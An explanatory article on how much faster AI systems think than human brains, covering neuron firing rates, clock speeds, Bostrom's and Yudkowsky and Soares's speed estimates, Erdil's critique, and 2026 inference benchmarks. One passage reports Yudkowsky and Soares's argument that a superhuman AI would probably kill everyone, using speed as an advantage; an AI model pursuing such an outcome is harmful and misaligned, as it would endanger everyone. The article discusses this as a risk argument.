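# Photonic, graphene and quantum computing and the speed gap between AI and human brains

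## The claim that computers think faster than brains

The speed gap between artificial intelligence and the human brain is how many times faster an AI system does a piece of thinking than a person does, on some stated measure. Interest in it began with the fact that the switches in a computer chip can open and close billions of times a second, while a nerve cell fires at most some hundreds of times a second. Several writers have inferred that a machine with human-level abilities could think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person. Some expect the gap to grow further if engineers move beyond today's silicon electronics to photonic processors, which do part of a calculation with light; transistors made of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick; or quantum computers, which can reach certain answers in fewer steps.

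The inference goes from the speed of a part to the speed of a mind, and a good deal of machinery lies in between.

### Neurons and axons

A neuron, or nerve cell, maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold of roughly −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which rapidly raises the voltage and opens more channels. Then the sodium channels close, potassium ions flow out, and the membrane returns to its resting voltage. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a second in most neurons.

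A neuron needs a short recovery time before it can fire again. In *Neuron firing rates in humans*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this recovery time to calculate a maximum of between 250 and 1,000 spikes a second. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured the peak directly in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*. They took slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, most of them with epilepsy, and injected increasingly strong currents into 92 cells of an especially fast type until the spikes began to collapse. On average, these cells peaked at 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 a second when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. The average firing rate across all neurons in the human brain is far lower than these peaks, with a best guess from AI Impacts of 0.1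 to 2 spikes a second.

The spike travels to other neurons along the axon, a long fibre. In a bare axon, the membrane has to regenerate the spike along the whole length, which takes time. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with small gaps. Current flows passively under the insulation, and the membrane regenerates the spike only at the gaps. *Increased Conduction Velocity as a Result of Myelination* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives conduction speeds of about 0.5 to 10 metres per second for bare axons and up to 150 for myelinated ones.

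Few connections inside the brain come near that upper figure. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) stimulated one patch of cortex in 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response at electrodes elsewhere on the brain's surface. In adults, signals between distant regions travelled at around 3 to 6 metres per second, with typical delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds. The delay is measured to the peak of the response, so it includes the time the receiving cells take to react. At the end of the axon, chemical messengers carry the signal across a tiny gap called a synapse and slightly change the voltage of the next neuron.

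### Transistors and clock rates

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Intel's *The Transistor's Pre-History* describes the usual kind, in which current enters at a source and leaves at a drain, passing through a channel with a gate on top. Current flows only when a voltage on the gate attracts charge into the channel. The on and off states stand for 1 and 0. A few transistors form a logic gate, such as one whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A few thousand logic gates can multiply two numbers.

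Transistors in digital logic switch billions of times a second. IEEE's *Transistor Switches* explains that smaller transistors allow higher clock rates because charge has less distance to cross in a shorter channel and the gate needs less charge to switch. NVIDIA says its Rubin processor, a chip for running AI models, has 336 billion transistors.

A clock signal, a voltage that alternates between high and low at a regular interval, synchronizes all these switches. In each clock step, the circuits take in new values, the transistors settle, and the chip stores the result for the next step. The clock rate is the number of steps per second. At 2 gigahertz (GHz) there are 2 billion, each lasting half a nanosecond. One step has to leave time for a signal to pass through several transistors in a row, so a processor's clock rate is always well below the rate at which one of its transistors could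 switch alone. A single step might complete only one stage of a multiplication.

### Neural networks, forward passes and tokens

The AI systems in question are neural networks, which take their name and a rough idea from the brain. An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight fixed during training, adds the products and applies a simple function f to the sum. A layer consists of many such neurons working on the same inputs. If W is the grid of a layer's weights and x is the list of its inputs, the layer's output is f(Wx). Computing Wx is a matrix-vector multiplication, a form of matrix multiplication. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions.

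None of those million multiplications depends on any other, so a chip with enough circuitry can do them all at once. But the layers must run in order, because each layer after the first needs the output of the one before it. One run of the data through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The number of steps that must run in sequence depends partly on a model's design. In the standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer runs two blocks of calculation one after the other. Ege Erdil points out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that engineers can run the two blocks in parallel instead, which roughly halves the number of serial operations in a forward pass.

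A language model processes and generates text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each forward pass usually produces one token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A 750-word answer therefore needs roughly 1,000 forward passes in a row.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from the start of one operation to its result. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token for each of 100 users, the machine's throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but each user receives 50. A second identical machine would double the throughput, but no user would get an answer sooner. The 50 tokens a second is the serial speed, the rate at which a system completes steps that must follow one another.

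The brain has very high throughput but low serial speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated its throughput at around 10^17 operations a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He treated this as close to an upper bound and compared it with a figure of 10^14, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated from the retina. However, Bostrom later estimated that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen.

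### Bostrom's comparison

That later estimate comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The passage lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, starting with two about speed.

One version of the claim compares components. Bostrom writes that neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a great many at once. This works well for recognising a face but badly for any procedure with a long chain of dependent steps, as many important algorithms have. Bostrom expected that a mind with both the brain's parallel pattern-matching and fast sequential processing would do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently.

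The other concerns communication. Axons carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while electronic processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Bostrom derived a limit on brain size from these speeds. If a signal must travel from any part of a brain to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way, enough to cover 60 centimetres at 120 metres per second. A sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system with the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet.

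Laboratory measurements change these ratios, but both stay in the millions. Replacing 200 Hz with the 453 Hz that Wang and colleagues recorded lowers the ratio of component speeds from 10 million to about 4.4 million. The ratio of communication speeds rises. Light is 2.5 million times faster than a signal travelling at 120 metres per second, but 50 to 100 million times faster than the signals that van Blooijs and colleagues measured between regions of the adult brain, which travel at 3 to 6 metres per second.

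Bostrom called a mind that exploited such ratios a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines it as an intellect that could do what a human does, but faster. Bostrom distinguished it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The simplest example would be fast hardware running a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain in enough detail to think as it does.

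*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines what a faster mind could do. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would read a book in a few seconds, write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and see a falling teacup take hours to reach the floor. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a millennium divided by a million is a little under nine hours.

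These speedups are hypothetical. Bostrom asks what life would be like at 10,000 times human speed, but in that passage he does not derive the number from the ratio of processor speed to neuron speed.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do derive it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and speed is one of the advantages they expect such an AI to have. They spell out the reasoning on the book's website, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* It goes like this:

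1. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second. Take one billion.
2. Even the fastest biological neurons fire about a hundred times a second. (The peaks measured in human tissue are three to five times higher.)
3. A transistor can therefore switch ten million times in a row in the time one neuron takes to fire once.
4. Suppose that doing the work of a single spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, each of which has to wait for the one before.
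5. Ten million divided by 1,000 is 10,000. Human-style thinking could therefore run 10,000 times faster than it does in a human, on hardware that already exists.

The argument depends mainly on the allowance of 1,000 in step 4, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain. They begin with a crude model in which every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuitry uses the current pattern to compute which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed. They concede that it probably could not do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and timing, and because a brain with fixed rules cannot learn. They therefore assume that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that those transistors change state 1,000 times in series for every spike, as they might if the pulse met 999 interactions along its path and each one altered the next. They consider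 this very generous to the brain.

This argument is about latency, because the operations they count are serial. It doesn't limit how many transistors can work in parallel, so a neuron that needed a million transistors at once would not change the 10,000 figure, though it would make the machine bigger and more expensive.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the 1,000 operations cover the information that a spike passes on, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron spikes. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand switches. They mean the figure as a lower bound on what physics permits once somebody knows which computations to run, not as a forecast of what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters. Critics, including Erdil, reject the inference from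 the speed of a chip's switches to the speed of an AI's thought.

### Why new hardware might widen the gap

Much of the appeal of photonic computing rests on the idea that faster switches make faster minds. Beth Kujan, writing for the IEEE Photonics Society, says that light moves much faster than electrons, heats the "wires" less, and has physics suited to the matrix-vector multiplication that neural networks depend on. Light also has great bandwidth, since beams of many colours can share one channel and each can carry its own data. Light's speed may matter less than it sounds, because although individual electrons drift slowly, the electrical signal they carry already crosses a computer at about two thirds of the speed of light. Sandberg (2018) judged that communication had already reached its fundamental speed limit, while computing power was still far from any such limit. Gwern's essay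 *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists photonics last among ten routes to faster text generation, after measures such as smaller models and higher clock rates. Gwern would not be surprised if all ten together cut one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, and wants readers to picture an intelligence that is "super-fast" even if it is not "super-smart".

Graphene is of interest because its fast-moving electrons might make transistors faster, which would allow a higher clock rate. Charge takes time to cross a transistor's channel, and a material that carries it faster would shorten that time without shrinking the transistor further. Electrons in graphene behave as though they had no mass, move at around a million metres per second, and in a clean sheet travel unusually far before they scatter. Popular accounts tend to rank materials by how fast they carry charge. For instance,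 the IT company Databarracks describes an exotic particle, the Weyl fermion, that could hypothetically carry charge a thousand times faster than common semiconductors and at least twice as fast as graphene.

Quantum computers are expected to save time by needing fewer steps. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a quantum algorithm manipulates many such combinations so that the routes to wrong answers tend to cancel out and the routes to right ones reinforce each other. This reduces the number of steps for certain problems. To find one marked entry in an unordered list of a million, an ordinary computer needs half a million look-ups on average, while a quantum algorithm needs somewhat under a thousand. This is called a quadratic speedup because the number of steps falls from N to about the square root of N. If enough of an AI's work consisted of such problems, it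 could finish sooner even on a machine whose individual steps were no quicker. Bostrom had already listed "maybe quantum computing" in the 1998 paper among the hardware to consider in the longer term.

A light beam, an electron in graphene and a quantum search are each fast in a different sense, but none of them is a thought. Each technology needs evidence that it shortens the time an AI takes to complete a thought, which for a language model is the time from the question to the last token of the answer.

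## What it means for an AI to think faster than a person

Someone who compares the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain may have any of five quantities in mind:

- Switching rate is how often the basic part changes state. For a neuron that means spikes per second. For a chip, people usually quote the clock rate.
- Signal speed is how fast a message travels from one part to another, in metres per second.
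- Serial speed, for a language model, is tokens per second for a single user.
- Throughput is the system's total work per second.
- Time to finish a task is how long it takes to get from the request to a result that is good enough to use.

Switching rate and signal speed are properties of components, and Bostrom's ratios in the millions compare components. The other measures are properties of a whole system, and only the time to finish a task reflects whether the answer is good.

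### A calculator, a chess engine and a language model

A cheap pocket calculator typically has a clock rate below one megahertz, over a thousand times lower than that of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that runs most language models. The calculator still multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. A language model that works through the same multiplication in writing might need a few hundred tokens, which takes several seconds at 50 tokens a second. The calculator finishes this task first despite its much lower switching rate and throughput, but it can't do other tasks that the model can, such as writing a letter.

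How much faster computers are than people also depends on the task. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit integers, but only about twenty times faster at producing text.

Chess engines show that a machine can process more per second than a person and still take longer to reach an equally good result. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but engines on ordinary PCs had ratings of 2400 to 2500, well below the best humans. These PCs had clock rates around a million times higher than the firing rate of a fast neuron, and they examined far more positions per second than any person could. Even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, as Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable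 Slowness of Being*, a review of how much information people handle per second. Erdil thinks a PC could have matched the best players, but only with orders of magnitude more time than they had. Another commenter doubted even that, because a PC with 16 megabytes of memory cannot make use of unlimited time and because people are better at choosing which lines to explore.

A common observation is that whenever an AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. Erdil considers this close to a tautology, because people say a program has mastered a game only once it beats the top players at ordinary time limits, which already requires it to be fast. Nobody said that computers had mastered Go when they would have needed absurd amounts of time to play it well.

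One commenter proposed comparing the speed of language models and people on the harder of the tasks that both can complete, since a task that only one can complete gives no ratio. The commenter estimated that the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people by this measure. Erdil was willing to say that a model is faster at a particular range of tasks, but not that it thinks faster in general. He was concerned that people use the general claim to predict that AI will speed up history, a prediction that depends heavily on whether the range includes work like scientific research.

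### How fast people are

Calculating how much faster an AI is than a person also requires a measure of human speed. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second, at three quarters of a word per token. Reading is somewhat faster, at 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or 5.3 tokens a second (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Most people type more slowly than they talk. In a Finnish study described by The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or 1.1 tokens a second.

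Reactions are harder to convert into tokens. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the human limits a machine would need to be our equal, puts the time the brain takes to process a complex image at up to 100 milliseconds. Choosing a response takes more time, which by Hick's law grows linearly with the information in the choice. Doubling the number of equally likely options adds one bit of information, so each doubling adds the same delay. Zheng and Meister put people's rate in experiments on choices like these at about 5 bits a second, or about 200 milliseconds per doubling.

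Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected information rates for a dozen activities and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, which at 5 characters a word is 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the text so far, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of them takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, or 10 bits.

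Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The study stage requires little movement, and one record holder finished it in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2^65 arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Another, who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, took in about 5 bits a second.

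The figure of 10 bits a second is accurate only to within a factor of a few. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 13 for listening to English. Much of the difference between the two language figures probably comes from different assumptions about how predictable language is.

The measure counts choices and leaves out how the body carries them out. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. A skilled Rubik's Cube solver makes perhaps a few decisions a second. Each turn also takes grip, joint movements and corrections by touch, which the measure doesn't count. Jiang leaves open whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in their behavior. If so, speech and typing rates understate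 the speed of human thought.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected to the estimate in a 2025 reply. According to Xie and Alanwar, they argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The disagreement therefore matters much more for comparing people with robots than for comparing them with language models, which do the deliberate kind of work.

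### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil's January 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* starts from how little a GPU can do in one clock step. NVIDIA's A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz, so a step lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds. Reading from the nearest cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip, takes about 30 steps, and reading from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Including the overhead of launching each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock steps.

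A small multiplication also leaves most of the chip idle. To use the arithmetic circuits at close to their full capacity, the matrices have to be large, and then each multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds or so. Erdil took a typical language model to have around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that have to run one after the other:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

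One forward pass every 20 milliseconds gives 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million clock steps.

A speed of 50 tokens a second, which Erdil describes as not too far from human reading speed, is about nine times the reading rate above and 15 times the rate of speech. On Zheng and Meister's measure, it comes to about 190 bits a second, or 19 times the human figure, if the model's text is as hard to predict as a person's. By these comparisons, an AI running at that speed handles text roughly 10 to 20 times as fast as a person, far less than ten million times.

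The figure of 50 tokens a second is now out of date. It assumes GPUs from early 2024 and an operator who wants to use them efficiently, and services on specialised chips have since gone well past it. Even Erdil's numbers allow for higher speeds. If each of the 200 multiplications took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could produce about 1,100 a second. To reach that speed, an operator would have to split the work over many chips, leave most of their capacity idle and somehow avoid any delay in passing data between them.

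Erdil prefers to compare throughput. He treats the brain as doing the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which is about what one H100, the A100's successor, can do, so a person and a GPU are about even by this measure. The language models of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so a machine with the brain's capacity could in principle run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the measure.

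| Measure | Brain | AI hardware of early 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 453 spikes a second (peak of fast human neurons) | 1.41 billion clock steps a second (A100) | about 3 million |
| Signal speed | 3–6 metres per second between distant regions | about 200 million metres per second in a wire | 30–70 million |
| Serial speed | 3.3 tokens a second (speech) | 50 tokens a second (Erdil's estimate) | 15 |
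| Throughput | about 10^15 operations a second (estimate) | about 10^15 operations a second (one H100) | 1 |
| Time to finish a task | depends on the task | depends on the task | from ten billion or more to below 1 |

One commenter objected that the two figures of 10^15 describe different things. A chip's figure is the number of multiplications a user can get from it each second. The brain's figure is an estimate of its internal computation, which nobody can use to do 10^15 multiplications a second, and some other process might produce the same thoughts with far less arithmetic. Erdil replied that the same would be true of a chip built to run a single neural network, and that the amount of computation is still worth knowing because the abilities of neural networks depend closely on it.

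That defence is reasonable when applied to how much thinking a machine can do, but it doesn't help much with how soon the machine finishes one line of thought, which depends on serial speed.

Erdil's point that speed comparisons should account for quality is harder to answer. A model with fewer layers runs fewer multiplications in sequence, so it produces tokens sooner, but the tokens are worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 took longer per token than the older GPT-3.5, but Erdil would still say that GPT-4 thinks faster on difficult tasks. He adds that ranking minds by tokens per second would imply that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. For the same reason, the ratio of 15 in the table is fair only where a model's sentence contains about as much thought as a person's. How often that is true depends on the model, and it was true less often in early 2024 than it is now.

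Another commenter noted that hardware that runs each step ten times faster can use an algorithm that needs ten times as many steps and still reach the same result in the same time. A machine with very fast parts might therefore answer no sooner than a person would, because its speed only makes up for inefficient methods.

### Replies to the objection

The argument started again in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their calculation that human-style thinking could run 10,000 times faster on existing hardware. One online critic called the calculation an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false". The AI safety researcher Max Harms asked what exactly was supposed to be wrong with it in his LessWrong thread, *Max Harms's Shortform*.

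One objection was that a neuron does far more work per spike than 1,000 transistor operations could, possibly as much as billions of operations. Harms replied that only sequential operations count toward the 1,000, however many run in parallel. To refute the calculation, a critic has to show that a single spike takes more than 1,000 sequential operations, and Harms saw no reason to think it does.

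Some of the confusion came from the phrase "transistor operations". Another participant suggested reading it as clock cycles, which keeps the ratio at 10,000 but doesn't limit how many transistors work in each cycle. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains around 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, so one multiplication involves about 20,000 transistors, but it can finish in about eight cycles. A thousand cycles are therefore enough for about 125 multiplications, one after another. Whether that is enough for a spike is still a guess, but it allows much more computation than a thousand flips of individual transistors.

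One commenter did the calculation for an actual chip, the H100, and found it only ten times faster than neurons. The estimate represented the connections among 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, as a 7,000 by 7,000 grid of weights. Multiplying two such grids takes about 700 billion operations, which an H100 can do in about a millisecond. But another commenter pointed out that updating the neurons once means multiplying the grid by a single list of 7,000 numbers, which takes only about 100 million operations. The chip can do that arithmetic in a fraction of a microsecond, so fixed delays take up most of the time. With Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the chip is about 2,000 times faster than the neurons, before counting the time it takes to fetch the weights from memory. That is a fifth of the 10,000 figure but 200 times the first commenter's result, at least for this very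 crude model of a neuron.

A commenter on Erdil's essay asked what would happen if every weight had its own multiplier. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 contains, and the commenter thought such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a larger chip needs a slower clock because signals take longer to cross it. A single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres, and light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second, which limits the clock to about 300 kilohertz. The commenter suggested splitting the machine into some 10,000 smaller chips with fast clocks, joined by optical links. Erdil pointed out that signals would still take time to travel between the chips, which has a similar effect on the time per token. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build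 the machine, because slower machines shared by many users earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

Other defenders of the 10,000 figure compare power density, the power a device uses per unit of volume, instead of clock rates. A commenter on Erdil's essay calculated that a high-end processor using about 100 watts per square centimetre, at a thickness of 1 millimetre, uses 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. A brain that uses 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres uses 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The ratio is 100,000, though in the 2025 discussion a defender of the book gave about 10,000 as a reasonable estimate. Designers usually use higher power density to raise the clock rate, so silicon that could run the brain's algorithms at all should have a lot of room to run them faster. The critic who had said "utterly false" found this convincing and withdrew the objection.

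The match in power density is weaker evidence than it appears. The result depends on the assumed thickness of the chip, and using 20 watts for the brain would halve it. A chip can also use its power to do more things at once or to move data around, and neither speeds up a chain of dependent steps. Power density is a good reason to think that silicon has headroom, but it doesn't show how much of that headroom would become serial speed.

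### Why the brain is slow

Brains may have evolved slow parts, even if faster ones are possible, because they have little energy available. This explanation came up in the 2025 discussion. The human brain runs on 20 watts (Yongjun Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), while a single H100 draws 700. The argument is that with so little power, the most efficient design is a very large memory in which everything happens slowly, because a small, very fast memory would do less thinking per watt.

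Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, and that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate. Doubling one axon's rate therefore quadruples its volume and energy use, while adding a second axon at the old rate carries the same total and only doubles them, so many slow axons use less space and energy than a few fast ones. If the relation held over the whole range, axons that signalled 100 times faster would need 10,000 times the energy.

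Jiang describes a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that the speed of an animal's muscles may also determine how fast its brain has to work. An animal gains little from deciding what to do long before it can move. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies, and the proteins that contract their muscles have similar basic properties.

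These explanations concern the speed of the parts and don't explain why a brain with billions of neurons follows only one train of thought at a time, which Meister described to Scientific American as "a deep mystery". Zheng and Meister mention one possibility, that brains first evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time.

A computer does not have to wait for muscles and can draw far more than the brain's 20 watts, so it does not have to work at the brain's pace. But its owners pay for electricity and want to get the most work from each chip, so they tend to make a similar compromise, doing a lot of work in parallel with each piece running fairly slowly.

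### What is left of the original argument

Neither side of the exchange disputes that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Harms adds that wires carry signals much faster than nerves do. Defenders of the allowance of 1,000 sequential steps per spike find it plausible, but nobody has shown that it is enough. Nobody yet knows which computations a machine would have to run to think as a brain does, but Yudkowsky and Soares take this as given when they say what the hardware could do.

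The speed of present-day AI doesn't follow from these premises. The delays Erdil describes show this, because a chip that needs millions of clock steps for each token can't get its speed from its clock rate in any simple way. They don't refute a claim about purpose-built machines, however. Erdil says that AIs can think faster than humans, but he rejects the factor of ten million and the reasoning behind it. If an AI does come to work 10 to 100 times faster than a person on all tasks, he expects the cause to be higher throughput or better software.

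## How fast AI runs today and what holds it back

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the Standard service. People speak at about 3.3 tokens a second, so Sol can write about 230 times as fast as a person talks.

The same two figures imply a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, or 16 times the speed of speech. That is close to Erdil's early 2024 estimate of 50 tokens a second for an efficiently run model. Ordinary service has hardly become faster since then, although the models are far more capable.

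### Speeds in late 2026

Sol Ultrafast runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each of its processors out of a whole silicon wafer. Since October, OpenAI has also offered the newer GPT-6 Astra in an Ultrafast mode that runs on Nvidia GPUs. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this mode runs at up to eight times Astra's Standard speed but gives no rate in tokens per second. OpenAI's developer guide *Fast mode* also lists Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI does not give the sizes of these models, so it is hard to tell how much of their speed comes from the hardware.

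Open models have known sizes, and the small ones run much faster. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is an accelerator built only for running models, using technology Nvidia licensed from the chipmaker Groq. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the accelerator at 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second for Cerebras's newest machine on Llama 3.3 70B, a model about twice the size of Gemma.

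The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports the highest figure, about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, for the HC1 chip from the Canadian startup Taalas. The chip has a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wired permanently into its circuits. The newsletter's author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, but anyone can try the chip through a public demo. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) left out a video of it because the text appears so quickly that the video would have looked like a still image.

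Ordinary GPUs have also become faster. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a software partner, TileRT, passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-weight model on one standard server with eight GPUs. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, independently tested TileRT's software on GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion weights, and got lower speeds of 494 tokens a second after a 1,000-token prompt and 340 after an 8,000-token one. Xiaomi and TileRT designed the fast version of MiMo together, which may account for some of the difference. In November, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported 848 tokens a second for a single session on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, up from 596 on the same rack about a month before.

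| Model and hardware | Weights | Tokens per second, one user | Origin of the figure | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | not published | about 54 | derived from OpenAI | 16 |
| GLM-5.1, eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | 744 billion | 340–494 | test by Shan and colleagues | 100–150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, Cerebras | not published | up to 750 | OpenAI | 230 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, eight GPUs | 1 trillion | over 1,000 | Xiaomi, via Gizchina | 300 |
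| Llama 3.3 70B, Cerebras CS-4 | 70 billion | 2,100–2,500 | Cerebras, via Hart | 640–760 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis, via Wheatley | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | about 17,000 | Taalas, via The Kaitchup | 5,000 |

The figure in the last row is already half the factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated for human-style thinking on existing hardware. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from July 2024, far below human ability, and Taalas weakened it further by storing each weight in only 3 to 6 bits.

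Besides quality, the ratios in the table leave out the time many models spend writing out their reasoning before they answer. At 750 tokens a second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer finishes in about 15 seconds. A person would need five minutes to speak the answer, so the model is about 20 times faster, not 230. The person might also have to stop and think, which would raise the ratio again. The rates also exclude the time a model takes to read the prompt and any time it spends waiting for a search or a program to finish. The ratio is higher if the comparison is with typing instead of speech. Sol Ultrafast is about 680 times faster than a person typing 1.1 tokens a second.

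### How a GPU produces one token

Llama 3.1 8B makes a convenient example because it fits on one GPU. To produce a token on an H100, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It turns the latest token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which becomes the input to the first layer.
2. It reads the layer's weights from memory. The weights sit in separate memory chips beside the processor, because the processor's own cache holds only about 50 megabytes.
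3. It also reads the stored results for all the earlier tokens in the text, known as the KV cache, which save it from processing the whole text again.
4. It multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the products.
5. It passes the output to the next layer and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has gone through every layer.
6. It picks a token from the final output and goes back to step 1 with that token.

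For a model with 8 billion weights, an H100 chip spends about 300 times as long reading the weights as doing arithmetic with them. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. The chip reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading them all takes 4.8 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 16 billion operations in total. At about 10^15 operations a second, the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds.

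Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts this into a formula. Let N be the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the arithmetic operations per second and b the number of users whose tokens the chip processes together. Then, for one GPU and short texts:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because the chip can do arithmetic on some weights while fetching others. For a single user, the larger time is the 4.8 milliseconds of reading, which limits the speed to about 206 tokens a second, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would not raise that limit.

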